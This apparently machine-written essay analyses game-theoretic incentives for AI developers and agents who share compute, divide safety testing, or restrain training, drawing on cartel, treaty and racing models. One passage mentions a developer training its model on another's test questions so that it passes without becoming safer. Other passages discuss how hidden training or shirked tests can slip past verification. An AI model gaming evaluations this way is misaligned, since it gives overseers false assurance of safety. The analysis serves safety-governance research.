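# Keeping AI developers and agents that share compute or safety testing from defecting

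## What members pool, how they defect and when deterrence works

AI developers can agree to share computing power (compute), divide safety tests among themselves, or hold back their next model while someone finishes testing the current one. States can make such agreements too, and so can AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A coalition is a group whose members have agreed to contribute compute, testing or restraint to a common end. Each member gains if the others do their part, but can usually gain a little more by quietly doing less itself. Economists have long studied this problem in cartels and environmental treaties.

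Suppose four developers, North, South, East and West, each release a new model every few months. Thorough testing is expensive, so they divide it. North checks all four models for help with biological weapons. South checks whether they can break into computer networks, East looks for signs that they deceive their users, and West tries to get around their restrictions with prompts. Each developer sends its results to the other three. They lend one another chips when a test needs more than the tester owns, and they have promised not to train larger models until the round of tests ends.

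The four members pool compute, testing work, test results and restraint. North cannot use a chip while it is on loan to South, but all four can read the same test report. Restraint involves handing nothing over, so anyone checking it has no transfer to inspect.

Defection is any breach of a member's duty. South shirks if it runs a third of the promised attacks and sends the others a report that looks complete. East makes a secret advance if it trains a larger model in a rented data centre while the others wait. West misuses what the group shares if it spends borrowed chips on its next product, or if it trains its model on North's test questions so that the model passes without becoming any safer. Exit is different because the member leaves openly. If North tells the others that it is leaving, they know they need another biological tester. Leaving may break a promise, if North had signed up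 for two years, but the other three can replan. If a member shirks and nobody notices, the others release models that they wrongly believe have been tested.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how companies can underinvest in safety without bad intentions. They would prefer safer systems, but testing takes money and time, and the delay may lose them the advantage of reaching the market first. The paper concedes that this advantage may be weak in AI, since late entrants can learn from the leader's research. If so, the pressure to cut corners is also weaker. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that there is a real risk of such a race to the bottom among today's leading laboratories and proposes joint safety research as one way to avoid it.

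### Who can free ride, and who would leave

A benefit is excludable if the group can withhold it from those who do not contribute. Test results are excludable because the other three can stop sending them to West, though they cannot take back what West has already read. The group cannot withhold a lower chance that some model causes a disaster, so everyone benefits from it, including a fifth developer outside the group. The University of Hawaii's *Public Goods*, a textbook chapter, uses national defence as its example of a nonexcludable good and describes patents as an attempt to make inventions excludable for a time.

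Free riding means benefiting from what the coalition produces without helping to produce it. South free rides when it shirks, and so does the fifth developer, though it is outside the coalition and breaks no promise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates cases in which people contribute resources from cases in which they restrain themselves, as with limits on pollution. For the four developers, the two cases differ mostly in the punishments available. If one member shirks a test, the others can cut it off from the other tests. If East breaks its promise of restraint, the others cannot make East alone bear the added danger, and the obvious response, resuming training themselves, increases the danger for all four.

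The definitions of a stable coalition come from the study of cartels. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. *(Un)stable vertical collusive agreements*, which extends these definitions to cartels of suppliers and their customers, specifies that the comparison includes the change in profits that the move itself causes. West should therefore compare its present position with its position outside a coalition of three that tests less, not outside an intact coalition of four. In *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) proved that a stable cartel always exists among a finite number of firms with identical costs, and that the firms outside it receive a disproportionate share of the benefits. Such a cartel need not be large; its size depends on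 costs and benefits, as economists have calculated for environmental treaties.

Core stability is stricter than internal stability because it also requires that no subgroup would do better by breaking away together. Suppose each developer earns 10 in the group of four and would earn 6 alone, while North and South, which own the most chips, could earn 11 each as a pair. The group is internally stable because no developer would gain by leaving alone, but it is not core-stable because North and South would gain by leaving together.

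All of these definitions concern moves that members make openly. A member that does best by staying may do even better by cheating while it stays, so the incentive to cheat requires a separate calculation.

### The deterrence condition

Let c be what a member earns in a round when it complies, d what it earns in a round when it defects, and u what it earns per round once the others have caught it and shut it out, where d > c > u. The detection probability p is the chance that the others find a defection in the round it happens. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a member gives to the next round relative to this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 counts as 9 if it comes next round and 8.1 if it comes the round after. A payoff that repeats every round forever is worth its amount divided by 1 − δ, so 10 per round is worth 100 at the same δ.

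Now let South consider shirking once and then going back to honest work. It gains d − c immediately. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and its later earnings are the same as if it had complied. With probability p the others stop sending it results, and from the next round on it earns u instead of c. The present worth of that loss is δ(c − u)/(1 − δ). South therefore has no reason to shirk if

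d − c ≤ δp(c − u) / (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the expected loss from detection, which must at least equal the gain from shirking to deter it. With c = 10, d = 14, u = 6 and δ = 0.9, the gain is 4. Exclusion lowers South's payoff by 4 per round from the next round on, for a discounted total of 36. So 36p must be at least 4, and the group deters South if it catches shirking at least 11 percent of the time.

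Under discounting, if no single defection followed by a return to compliance is profitable after any history, no longer plan of cheating is profitable either. This standard result, the one-shot deviation principle, means that checking single defections is enough even though South could shirk in every round. The check must also cover histories in which a member has already defected. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) analyses companies that sell answers from AI models and post a deposit, called a stake. They forfeit a fraction of it each time an auditor catches them using a cheaper model. Each fine shrinks the deposit available for later fines, while cheating still saves money on every answer, so a penalty that just deters the first offence can leave steady cheating profitable. Complete and permanent exclusion, as in the example of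 the four developers, avoids this problem.

The condition has to hold for each form of defection separately. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) divides the temptation to defect by a measure of how visibly the defection changes what others observe, and the largest such ratio sets the requirement for the whole system. In simplified form, for the four developers, the gain divided by the detection probability must not exceed 36. Suppose their options look like this:

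| Defection | Gain, d − c | Detection probability | Gain ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| South runs half its tests | 4 | 25% | 16 |
| East trains a larger model in secret | 12 | 40% | 30 |
| South drops the most tedious few tests | 0.5 | 1% | 50 |

With these numbers, the group deters the two serious breaches but not the petty one. Small shirking that nobody can see may be the hardest breach to stop, and its effects accumulate if all four members do it in every round.

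Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, and most of them appear in the formula. A low advantage from defecting means a small d − c. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same work, gives the example of USB connectors, whose makers gain little by departing from the standard because their product would then fit almost nothing. High shared gains from cooperation raise c, and high shared losses from mutual defection lower u if the punishment is an end to cooperation. The formula has no term for low exposure, meaning that a member loses little when it complies and another does not, because the derivation assumed that the other three comply. A developer that doubts this may refuse to join even when the condition holds, which is why trust, the remaining factor, comes first on the list.

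### Members who expect to leave

The 11 percent figure also holds only if South expects to still be a member when the punishment comes. Suppose each member has a 20 percent chance of leaving each round, for example because of a takeover or a change of strategy. Exclusion doesn't hurt a company that has already left, so South should weigh the next round by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The loss then falls from 36 to about 10.3, and p must reach 39 percent. The threshold rises only because the relationship is expected to be shorter, since the temptation and the punishment per round are unchanged.

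Shang and colleagues calculate their discount factor from the chance that a provider leaves and the cost of tying up capital. Using records of departures from EigenLayer, a service that manages such deposits on the Ethereum blockchain, they estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 percent of providers leave per day. The cost of capital is at most 0.02 percent, so it affects the discount factor far less than departures do. Together, these rates imply a daily discount factor of 0.985 or more, but Shang and colleagues use 0.92 to 0.98 and call the implied horizon conservative. More generally, Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990) proved in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that, under imperfect monitoring, a lower discount factor never widens the range of average payoffs that a self-enforcing arrangement can deliver.

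The 39 percent figure applies to a group that replaces any company that leaves and carries on. If the group instead dissolves when any of its four members leaves, its chance of surviving a round is only 0.8 to the fourth power, or 41 percent. The discount factor then drops to 0.37 and the loss from exclusion to 2.3. Since the gain from defecting is 4, even certain detection doesn't deter it. Deterrence is stronger if the punishment can continue after a company leaves, for instance because future partners hear of the offence. It is weakest if South knows that this round is its last, because South then has no future in the group to lose. In that case the other three need to hold something South has already handed over, such as a stake.

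### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumed that the group never punishes an honest member. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, dropped that assumption for cartels: when demand fluctuates, a low price may be due to cheating or to weaker demand. For the four developers, let q be the chance per round that an honest member looks guilty and is excluded. Defecting now raises the chance of exclusion by only p − q, and membership is worth less because every honest member will probably be excluded by mistake eventually. The right-hand side becomes δ(p − q)(c − u)/(1 − δ(1 − q)). At q = 5 percent, with δ back at 0.9, p has to rise from 11 to 21 percent, and the value of honest membership falls from 100 to about 88.

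Better statistics help only up to a point. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who test one another's conduct for deviation and switch to permanent punishment once enough evidence has accumulated. One of its two tests caps the probability of ever punishing an innocent player, but it works only against players who deviate in the same way every round. The other handles any pattern of deviation but lacks that overall cap. A coalition could also respond to weak evidence with something milder than expulsion. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes escalating from requests for clarification to focused investigation, and then to a precautionary shutdown of the suspect's chips. It also suggests partial penalties, so that nobody can build a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

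Punishers may also prefer to forgive. Once the group has caught and excluded South, it has no network tester, and the other three would earn more by taking South back. If South foresees that they will relent after three rounds, the loss it fears falls from 36 to 9.8, and p has to reach 41 percent to deter it. Theorists often assume that punishers will follow through. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), for example, proves that two sufficiently patient agents can sustain compliance with a contract when detection is certain, assuming that mutual defection is a credible threat. With the four developers' payoffs, δ would have to be at least 0.5.

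The formula's most serious omission is that a single defection could settle the outcome permanently. The formula compares one round's gain with a long future of lost cooperation, so it assumes that this future will come and that the others will still be able to punish the defector. If East's secret model gives it a lead that the other three can never close, being excluded from their test results won't matter to East. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms that risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, leaving no later round in which to punish anyone. How serious this objection is depends on what AI development is like. Askell and colleagues point out that it may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, and a repeated game fits such a race reasonably well.

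Even where deterrence works on paper, a member that defects anyway can have a good chance of success. At p = 11 percent, a member that shirks by mistake or out of bravado gets away with it 89 times in 100. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds something similar for two countries that restrain their AI programmes. Deterrence there does not need near-certain detection, but at the threshold a secret advance still succeeds about 68 percent of the time. Such odds may be tolerable when the defection is a few skipped tests.

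### What an inspector can observe

The analysis so far has treated p as given, but in practice it depends on what the other members check. Verification means checking a member's claim against evidence that does not rest on its word. It can concern an input (has South set aside the chips it promised?), an action (did it run the tests on them?) or a result (are the findings genuine?). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers a goal for each: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not running a large training job, and confirming that evaluations of a model are authentic.

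Inputs are the easiest to see. AI chips are specialised and sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power, while an algorithm or a dataset leaves hardly any physical trace, as Baker and colleagues note. But having chips available doesn't prove that a member is making an effort. To check actions, an inspector can ask for a log of everything the chips did, rerun samples of it, and confirm that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a violation. This evidence is noisy. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that an operator declares as 10²⁵ arithmetic operations but that took 1.5 times as many, because the chips repeated some steps to save memory. If an inspector allows for gaps of that size, a member could hide a violation within them.

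Test results can be the least informative evidence, even though they look the most direct. If South reports that it found no way to make West's model attack a network, the model may be safe, or it may be dangerous and South may have tested it carelessly. Scher and Thiergart say self-reported evaluations give "very little confidence" on their own. An inspector can repeat some of the tests, or compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the tested model is the one on sale. Neither step shows that the tests revealed everything the model can do, which Scher and Thiergart think may be impossible to prove for sufficiently advanced systems.

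Some defections may go unobserved. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the computing that a party declares from searching for computing that it does not declare. The others can confirm that South ran its tests by examining only the work South reports. To confirm that East trained nothing larger, they must also establish that East has no hidden data centre and no unreported use of a known one. A promise to do something, such as run tests, is therefore easier to verify than a promise to refrain.

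Evidence can also come late, which weakens deterrence. If proof of a defection surfaces five rounds later than usual, the punishment also starts five rounds later, and South gives it less weight when deciding whether to shirk. At δ = 0.9, the required detection probability rises from 11 to at least 19 percent. With the 20 percent turnover, where δ is 0.72, the same delay cuts the loss from certain exclusion to 2, half of what South gains by shirking once. Parties can shorten the delay by declaring and checking more often, at a cost that Baker and colleagues take to be roughly proportional.

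## How many members an environmental treaty can hold

Environmental treaties are voluntary coalitions, since no world government can make a country sign one or stay in it, and economists have modelled them that way for more than thirty years. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. The deterrence condition dealt with members who cheat while they stay. Most of the work on treaties is about the earlier question of how many countries will openly join and remain when each is free to leave.

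### The participation game

The standard economic model of environmental treaties comes from the study of cartels. Each country first decides whether to join. The members then choose the policy that maximises their combined payoff, while each outsider does what is best for itself. d'Aspremont and colleagues had analysed price-fixing firms this way, and in their numerical example the only stable cartel has three members, whether the industry has four firms or four hundred. A decade later economists applied the model to pollution. Carraro (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable agreements exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, concluded that treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

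An example with ten identical AI developers shows why. Each developer's safety tests benefit all ten equally, and we assume for now that nobody can withhold the benefit. Each developer's payoff is the total testing done by all ten, minus half the square of its own testing. *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), works through the same game for ten countries, with every payoff 400 times larger.

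A developer on its own tests 1 unit, because beyond that point further testing costs it more than it gets back. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all of them, so each member tests k units. The payoffs are then as follows:

| Members, k | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | A member's gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
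| 5 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 34 | 65.5 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

If all ten join the coalition, each earns 50, compared with 9.5 if there is no coalition. But if one leaves, it earns 81.5, because it avoids most of its testing costs and still benefits from the other nine's testing. When a member leaves a coalition of k members, it tests k − 1 fewer units, and each of the k − 1 remaining members tests one unit fewer because the coalition has one fewer beneficiary. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) in benefits but saves (k² − 1)/2 in costs. The saving exceeds the loss when k is more than 3.

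So no coalition of more than three is stable. In a coalition of three, each member earns the same whether it stays or leaves. A pair is therefore also stable, since a third developer would gain nothing by joining. If a third does join, the three members earn 11.5 each and the seven outsiders earn 15.5 each. This coalition raises the combined payoff from 95 to 143, compared with 500 under full cooperation.

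Making testing cheaper or more valuable doesn't raise the limit of three members because, as Harstad (2024) points out in *On International Cooperation*, it scales the reward and the penalty for leaving by the same factor. The shape of the costs and benefits matters more. FAO compares four versions of the game. The stable coalition has no members in one, two in another and three in the version above. In the fourth, it can include anything from none to all of the countries, depending on the parameter values, but when there are many countries, a large coalition is stable only if cooperation would change very little.

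The limit also means that the agreement captures a smaller share of the possible gains as the industry grows. Three members capture 67 percent when there are four developers, 12 percent when there are ten and 3 percent when there are twenty. The share falls even if no member leaves, as long as new developers join the industry but not the agreement.

### Benefits that outsiders do not get

Now suppose the members can keep their test results to themselves. In the full coalition each still earns 50, but an outsider has only its own unit of testing and earns 0.5. No member wants to leave, every outsider wants to join, and the members gain from each newcomer that does its share, though this is hard to judge if the newcomer has no record. Full membership is therefore the only stable outcome. It is also core-stable, because each member of a breakaway group of k would earn k²/2, which is less than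 50 when k is less than ten.

The members need to withhold only about 39 percent of the benefit of their testing from a leaver, because a leaver that still received 61 percent would earn slightly less than 50. Whether they can withhold that much depends on how much of the benefit comes from the test reports and how much from the lower risk of disaster.

When non-members also get a coalition's main benefit, the coalition can add another benefit that only members get. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty. *Earth stewardship* credits the treaty's success partly to the threat of these restrictions. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* explains that they also stopped manufacturers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members. A fund helped poorer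 countries pay to phase out the chemicals.

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club on similar lines, whose members would give one another trade benefits and deny them to everyone else. A club appeals because it puts more pressure on outsiders as it gains members. Suppose each member of the developers' coalition imposes a loss of t on every outsider. Leaving a coalition of k members then means losing (k − 1)t, and a member stays if t is at least (k − 3)/2. The coalition grows to seven members at t = 2 and to ten at t = 3.5.

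That calculation assumes that penalties don't hurt the members that impose them. Cutting a leaver off from test results does them little harm, but a tariff also hurts importers in the country that levies it. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may not be credible or legitimate. He recommends splitting the climate problem into separate, linked agreements on individual gases.

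### Threatening to dissolve

A minimum participation clause seems to offer an easier solution. Under such a clause, the agreement binds nobody until a stated number have joined. Suppose the ten developers set the number at ten. If all of them sign, each earns 50. If any one refuses, the agreement fails and every developer, including the one that refused, earns 9.5.

But the other nine will not let the agreement fail, because they earn 9.5 each by dissolving it and 41.5 each by carrying on without the tenth. A developer that foresees this will leave and earn 81.5. Lowering the minimum number of members does not make the threat credible, because even two developers earn 10 each by staying together, which is still more than 9.5.

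The clause still helps developers join. A developer that began testing 10 units while the other nine tested 1 each would earn −31, so nobody wants to go first. With the clause, nobody has to, so early signers are protected from carrying the burden alone. But the clause does little to stop anyone from leaving later.

An agreement is renegotiation-proof if, after any breach, the members have no common interest in dropping the prescribed response. The clause fails this test, and so does the simplest punishment in a repeated game. Suppose the ten developers meet every round and threaten to end cooperation for good if anyone cheats. A cheat earns 90.5 in the round of the breach, more than an open leaver, because the others are still testing 10 units each. It then earns 9.5 in each later round. The threat would deter any developer with a discount factor of at least 0.5, and FAO shows that this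 figure is the same for any number of countries. But once somebody has cheated, each of the ten would earn 50 a round by forgiving and 9.5 by punishing.

The threat is credible only if the punishers do at least as well by punishing as by forgiving. They could require the offender to test 25 units for one round, while they test only 3.5 each, before cooperation resumes. Each punisher earns about 50.4 in that round, so none has a reason to call off the punishment, and the offender earns −256. If the offender refuses, the others stay at 3.5 and it earns at most 32 a round until it accepts. It accepts only if its discount factor is at least about 0.94. Full cooperation among ten developers is possible under this scheme, but it requires far more patience than the simple threat seemed to require, and an offender willing to accept a large one-round loss.

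Credibility can also directly limit how many members a treaty can hold. In one version of the game with diminishing benefits, FAO finds that at most 67 countries can sustain full cooperation, even if they are extremely patient. If abatement costs about a third less, the maximum rises to 102, but the gains from cooperating fall by more than half for a group of a given size.

### The record of real treaties

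Real treaties often have far more than three members. About 150 countries signed each of the 1992 conventions on climate and biological diversity, and nearly every country has joined the 2015 Paris Agreement. Harstad notes that economists have called this mismatch with their models the paradox of international agreements.

FAO resolves the paradox by arguing that large treaties require little more of their members than they would have done anyway. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 partly supports this. Only 37 countries committed to cut emissions, and Barrett judged their limits too generous. When Canada withdrew in 2011, the other parties did not dissolve the treaty in response, as one would expect from the example of the nine developers. The Paris Agreement has far more members, but in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett argues that it does not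 address free riding, since countries benefit from global cuts whatever they contribute.

There is little evidence for this explanation. Nobody can observe what countries would have done without a treaty, and Harstad considers the two global climate agreements of this kind too few to learn much from without theory.

Montreal is the most encouraging case, but it is hard to interpret because, besides the trade restrictions, it had advantages that climate treaties lack. Reasonable substitutes for the chemicals were available, and most countries expected the benefits of action to exceed the costs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that for some influential states the balance favoured acting even alone. A sceptic could therefore say that Montreal held together because it required little that its leading members would not have done anyway. I'd be wary of attributing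 its success to the trade threat alone, but also of dismissing the threat, which mattered most for countries with less to gain from acting.

### Paying others to join

Members can also use side payments. Carraro found that transfers financed by the coalition itself can enlarge it, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. Suppose three of the ten developers are members, earn 11.5 each, and have committed to stay. A fourth developer earns 15.5 outside and would earn 14 inside. If each of the three pays it 0.5, it loses nothing by joining, and they end up with 13.5 each. Without the commitment, any one of the three could then leave and earn 15.5 itself.

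Five committed developers could recruit the other five and still gain slightly. Each recruit must receive the 81.5 it could earn by being the only one to leave, so each committed member hands over 31.5 and keeps 18.5, compared with the 17.5 it would earn in a coalition of five. If no developer is committed, no division of the payoff would keep all ten in, because together they would demand 815 and the full coalition produces only 500.

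*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) models four countries, three that suffer from pollution and one that does not. The unaffected country earns 3.076 in the full coalition and 4.5 outside it, so it leaves. An exit cost of at least 1.424, the difference between the two payoffs, makes the full coalition stable.

Paying the unaffected country 1.424 would not hold the coalition together, because if the other three split the payment equally, each of them would then gain about 0.4 by leaving. What each country could earn by leaving alone adds up to 29.0 across the four, but the full coalition has only 27.8 to distribute, so side payments can't remove the incentive to leave for all of them at once. An exit cost makes leaving less attractive for every member.

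Grabisch and colleagues also propose dividing the proceeds by giving each country what it added to the coalition's total when it joined. Averaged over the possible orders of joining, this gives the unaffected country its 4.5 and leaves each of the others better off than with no agreement. In any single case, however, a country's share depends on when it joins. When two countries form a pair, the first receives only what it would have earned alone and the second receives the whole gain from cooperating. Under this rule, every country might therefore wait for another to join first.

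### Whether the full coalition ever forms

The two-stage game assumes that a leaver expects everyone else to stay. If developers look further ahead, larger coalitions can survive. Harstad describes a version in which members can leave but never return. A coalition of four still breaks up, because the leaver knows that the remaining three will stay. But a member of a coalition of five knows that if it leaves, another will follow and the group will shrink to three. It would then earn 15.5 as an outsider, compared with 17.5 if it stays. The next stable size is eight. Ten developers still fall short of full cooperation, because a member of the full coalition expects the group to settle at eight if it leaves, and it would then earn 65.5, compared with 50 if it stays.

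Members may also respond to a free rider by signing only a short agreement, in the hope that it will return for the next one. This response is milder than dissolution and therefore more credible. Countries invest less in clean technology when a new negotiation is near, because a country that has already invested will come under pressure to accept deeper cuts. Long agreements avoid this problem, but under a short one the members invest less, and the free rider suffers along with them. Harstad shows that this prospect can sustain coalitions of well over three countries. Developers could similarly agree to only one round of tests at a time, and put off spending on shared equipment, until the missing developer comes back. The threat works only if that developer matters enough for the others to wait.

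Even a coalition that would last may never form. In the four-country example, countries join or leave one at a time, and moves that bring larger gains are more likely. With a high enough exit cost, the full coalition is stable, but it forms only about 19 percent of the time, when the unaffected country moves first. Otherwise two of the affected countries form a pair, no third country wants to join, and the process stops.

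In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) separates the same two questions and reaches a more hopeful answer to the first. Countries in his model can sign agreements on top of earlier ones, as when two regional carbon markets link up. He proves that the full coalition, once reached, lasts at any discount factor. His result differs from the one for the ten developers because the rules for leaving are different. In Heitzig's model, ending an agreement also ends every larger agreement built on it, so the other members cannot simply carry on without the one that left. He does not analyse what happens when one member withdraws and the rest stay coordinated, which is what breaks up the coalition of ten. He also assumes that members can make side payments of any size.

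Whether the full coalition always forms in his model is an open question. It does form with three players, when players are impatient enough, or when every player prefers every version of full cooperation to every partial arrangement. Outside these cases, the players might keep forming and dissolving partial agreements forever. Although patience helps deterrence, it hinders full cooperation here because a patient player loses little by holding out for a better share.

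How members share the gains strongly affects whether full cooperation forms. If they divide only the current period's gain, a player may block full cooperation to avoid locking in a poor share. If they divide the gain over the whole future, and every agreement is worthwhile on that basis, Heitzig proves that the full coalition forms within n − 1 steps for n players.

### When the members are few, unequal and rivals

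Frontier AI developers differ from the countries in these models in three ways, not all of which make cooperation easier. One difference that helps is that there are few developers. Among four identical developers with the original payoffs, a coalition of three captures two thirds of the possible gains, leaving only one company to win over or tolerate.

Developers are also unequal. Harstad reports that differences between countries often shrink the stable coalition, but that transfers can bring a large one together when the differences are extreme. Suppose that North gains five times as much from each unit of testing as South, East and West do, perhaps because it has the most customers to lose after an accident. The full coalition of four then earns a total of 128. North would earn 57.5 by leaving alone, and each of the others would earn 21.5 by doing the same, which adds up to 122. North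 can therefore pay the other three enough to stay and still earn more than it would by leaving. Four equal developers cannot do this, because together they earn 32 and would need 38 to stay. But if North leaves, nobody can finance the payments.

The most serious difference between AI developers and the countries in the treaty models is rivalry. A developer that leaves a coalition may take customers from those that stay, whereas countries that cut pollution do not usually hope to put one another out of business. The original cartel model is closer to this situation, because its members hold back production to raise the price and outsiders sell more at that price. If the benefit of testing leaks to everyone, the leaver gains any customers it wins on top of the 31.5 it already gains by leaving the group of ten. If the members can withhold the benefit, the leaver has to win business worth more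 than 49.5 to make up for its loss, and a decisive lead in AI might well be worth that much.

Rivals may also disagree about whom to admit, although in the simple game with excludable benefits every member welcomes every newcomer. Heitzig gives the example of a large seller of emission permits that does better in a market without one of its competitors than in a global one. A leading developer could likewise gain by keeping a close rival out of a testing coalition, particularly if customers or regulators treated membership as a sign of safety.

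## Rival laboratories that slow down without a contract

The countries in the treaty models can sign a treaty, but AI laboratories may have no equivalent. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. Without a contract, a laboratory will slow down only if doing so is in its interest, given what it expects its rivals to do.

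### Cutting corners to finish first

Later models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

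Suppose no team knows how capable it is, so all n teams choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster, but only if that team wins. The two effects balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is zero with two teams, 33 percent with three and 60 percent with five. A team with more rivals is less likely to win, so the danger from its own carelessness matters less to its decision. Halving the enmity e lowers the risk with five teams to 20 percent.

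Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows its own capability but not the others', and if capability matters much more than corner-cutting. The winner will then probably be a team capable enough not to need to cut corners. The bigger limitation for our purposes is that the teams choose only once. No team can see another cutting corners and respond, so restraint by one team can never lead another to hold back.

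### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can respond to each other. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Development itself costs nothing.

A safety threshold represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below it. Once the more capable firm passes it, both face a hazard λ, the rate at which a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard stays the same or rises as the distance above the threshold grows. If firms pause above the threshold, the hazard continues until the threshold catches up.

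Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, with α > β. A firm races by developing at full speed (1) and paces by developing only as fast as safety work keeps up, which is speed g for a firm on the threshold.

Fudenberg and Koh's model contains no testing duties. One can still treat a skipped test as an advance, because a developer that releases an AI model before finishing the tests has gone further than safety work supports, though Fudenberg and Koh don't propose this. The fit is imperfect because their threshold rises at speed g whatever the firms do, whereas the tests that North, South, East and West run help raise it. Shirking would both slow the threshold's rise and let capability run ahead of it.

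### When slowing down pays

Suppose North and South are level and exactly on the threshold, and the hazard is a constant λ once either passes it. Let the discount rate r be 0.2 a year, α − β be 0.1 and g be 0.5. If both pace, profits grow at 5 percent a year without risk, and a profit stream that starts at 1 is worth 1/(0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67. If both race, profits grow at 10 percent a year, but the stream may end at any moment, so it is worth 1/(0.1 + λ). Both therefore do better by pacing if λ exceeds 0.05, which is roughly a 5 percent chance of disaster a year.

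This comparison shows what the two firms would choose if they could choose together, but it doesn't by itself show that pacing is an equilibrium, in which neither firm could gain by changing only its own plan. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, joint pacing is worth 6.67 and joint racing 5. If South races whatever happens, its models create the danger and North's restraint adds no safety. North would then earn 2.86 by pacing forever and 5 by racing.

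Whether pacing can last depends on what each firm does when the other gets ahead. Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further and then holds back until its rival catches up, but it keeps racing if it would lose too much by waiting. Firms that are level race up to the threshold, pace along it, and pause if they are somewhat above it. They race if they are too far above it, which with the numbers above means that safety work would need more than about 2.3 years to catch up.

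If one firm breaks away, its rival catches up, and then both can wait again. This response is much milder than the permanent exclusion that North, South, East and West threatened one another with.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves when each strategy is an equilibrium, using the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it.

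| Effective hazard | In the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.05 | Racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium paces forever from a tie on the threshold |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.15 | Pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not |

These results cover plans that depend only on the current capabilities and threshold, not on how the firms got there. Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth, but the firm recovers (1 − g)β if its rival slows too. The hazard cutoff for slowing together is therefore lower than the cutoff for slowing alone. Above the upper cutoff, a leader on the threshold would pace for a while even against a rival that never stops.

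In the middle region, North and South could end up with 6.67 each or 5 each, depending on what each expects of the other. They are in a better position than the ten developers in the treaty game, who gained by leaving even when they expected everyone else to stay. Public statements, such as those by several AI chief executives supporting pacing in September 2026, may help here if rivals believe them.

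Firms can also use plans that depend on past conduct, such as threatening to race forever after any breach. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing. At low hazard, plans of this kind may still allow outcomes other than permanent racing. To prove that level firms on the threshold must race forever in every equilibrium with such plans, Fudenberg and Koh also need r plus the effective hazard to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 1.3 in the example, far above any value the firms there face.

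The most profitable form of cooperation is also not always the safest. If the hazard is constant and in the middle region, and r + λ is below α, both firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. In the example, this is possible for hazards from 0.05 up to 0.1.

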